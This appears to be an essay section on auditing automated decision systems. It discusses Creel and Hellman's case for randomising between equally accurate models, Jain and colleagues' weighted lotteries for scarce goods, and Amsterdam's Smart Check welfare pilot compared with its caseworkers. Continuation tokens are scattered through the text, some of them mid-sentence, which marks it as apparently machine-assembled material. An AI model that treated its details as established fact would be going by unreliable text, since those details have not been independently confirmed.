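An ordinary audit can easily miss this kind of exclusion. Creel and Hellman note that a program can meet the usual fairness standards and still misjudge the same few people every time. They also note that audits of small groups often ignore any group below a minimum size, whereas they are concerned about even a single person whom every employer rejects. To find that person, an auditor would have to link decisions from many employers, so auditing one company is not enough.

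They tolerate isolated arbitrary decisions, with exceptions such as criminal justice and cases where an organisation has promised to use certain criteria. An insurer has promised to pay valid claims, and Amsterdam's residents are entitled to welfare if they qualify. By the same reasoning, both the insurer and the city owe people more than an employer owes a job applicant, and even one wrong refusal is serious.

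### Deliberate randomness

Creel and Hellman recommend choosing at random between equally good models. They imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are well qualified. One model selects all of the ten except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. If 20 employers use the first model, all 20 reject Juan. If each employer tosses a coin to choose between the models, the chance that all 20 reject him is about one in a million, and the average accuracy is the same. Each employer has to toss its own coin, because a vendor that tossed once for all its customers would still exclude either Juan or Alice everywhere.

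Jain and colleagues extend this idea to scarce goods such as donated organs. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a person's claim to a good does not disappear because somebody else's is slightly stronger. The fair procedure is then a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim:

wᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

Here cᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, and the sum covers everyone still waiting. Two patients with claims of 0.9 and 0.6 would have a 60% and a 40% chance of receiving a kidney. A hospital that always chose the higher score would give the second patient no chance, even though the scores are uncertain and might be in the wrong order. But if the scores are right, the lottery gives the kidney to the person with the weaker claim 40% of the time, and not everyone will think the added fairness is worth that. Other researchers whom Jain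 and colleagues cite take the opposite approach to predictive multiplicity, training models to disagree less or abstaining when the models disagree.

Deliberate randomness does not prevent an audit if the organisation records the probabilities. An auditor can check a 60:40 lottery by counting the results of many draws. If the organisation fixed its random numbers in advance and gave an outsider a fingerprint of them, the auditor can check a single draw as well. But nobody knows how likely a blurry receipt is to change a label unless somebody has measured it. An auditable system may therefore give identical cases different labels, as long as the auditor can find out how often it does.

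A lottery would be a bad way to decide which valid claims to pay, because the insurer owes payment on all of them. But when investigators can't examine every suspicious claim, the insurer could reasonably use a lottery to choose among equally suspicious ones. Those investigations would also provide some of the randomly selected labels that monitoring requires.

### How people compare

Unusually, Amsterdam also applied its bias test to caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The pilot model had the same bias, while the first model had the opposite one. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. When the city ended the pilot, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased.

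It is hard to justify holding the model to a stricter standard than the caseworkers only because the caseworkers' faults are less visible. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to its auditors, the city's executive agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

These results concern bias, which is different from inconsistency. If all caseworkers were equally suspicious of women, they would be biased but consistent. To measure inconsistency, the city would have to give the same applications to several caseworkers separately and count how often they disagreed. The closest evidence is the city's admission that the labels from past investigations were open to subjective interpretation. This suggests that caseworkers would sometimes disagree, but it doesn't show how often, or whether they treated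 similar applicants less consistently than Smart Check did.

Human inconsistency may keep errors from falling on the same applicants every time. An applicant whom one caseworker distrusts might get a more sympathetic one next time, whereas a fixed model always gives the same application the same score. But the odds of getting a more sympathetic caseworker are unknown. Auditors also can't rerun a caseworker's judgement with a corrected form, so they have to work from records and random samples. They can measure a caseworker's error rate this way without assuming that the caseworker is consistent, so they can do the same for a classifier.

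### The claim that survives

Auditability requires an organisation to know how reliable its system is, even if the system is not very reliable. An auditor can vouch for future decisions if somebody has tested a limit on the error rate under stated amounts of noise and shift, or if the organisation will keep comparing a random sample of decisions with the truth. A system with a limit of 30% could still be auditable, although few people would want to use it. The system must also be consistent if the auditor wants to use one examined decision to judge another that nobody has examined. To reconstruct past decisions, an auditor needs only the records and access to the parts of the system that made those decisions.

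With a tested limit, the insurer can promise an error rate as long as its claims stay within stated conditions, such as a maximum share of handwritten ones. If it relies on monthly sampling alone, it can promise only to notice a serious decline within a certain time, and customers will bear the errors until then. Amsterdam limited the number of people exposed to such errors by running a short pilot, and fewer than 1,600 applications had gone through the model when the city stopped. Where a wrong decision is hard to reverse, an organisation should have a tested limit before it starts, because monitoring would detect the problem too late for the first people affected.
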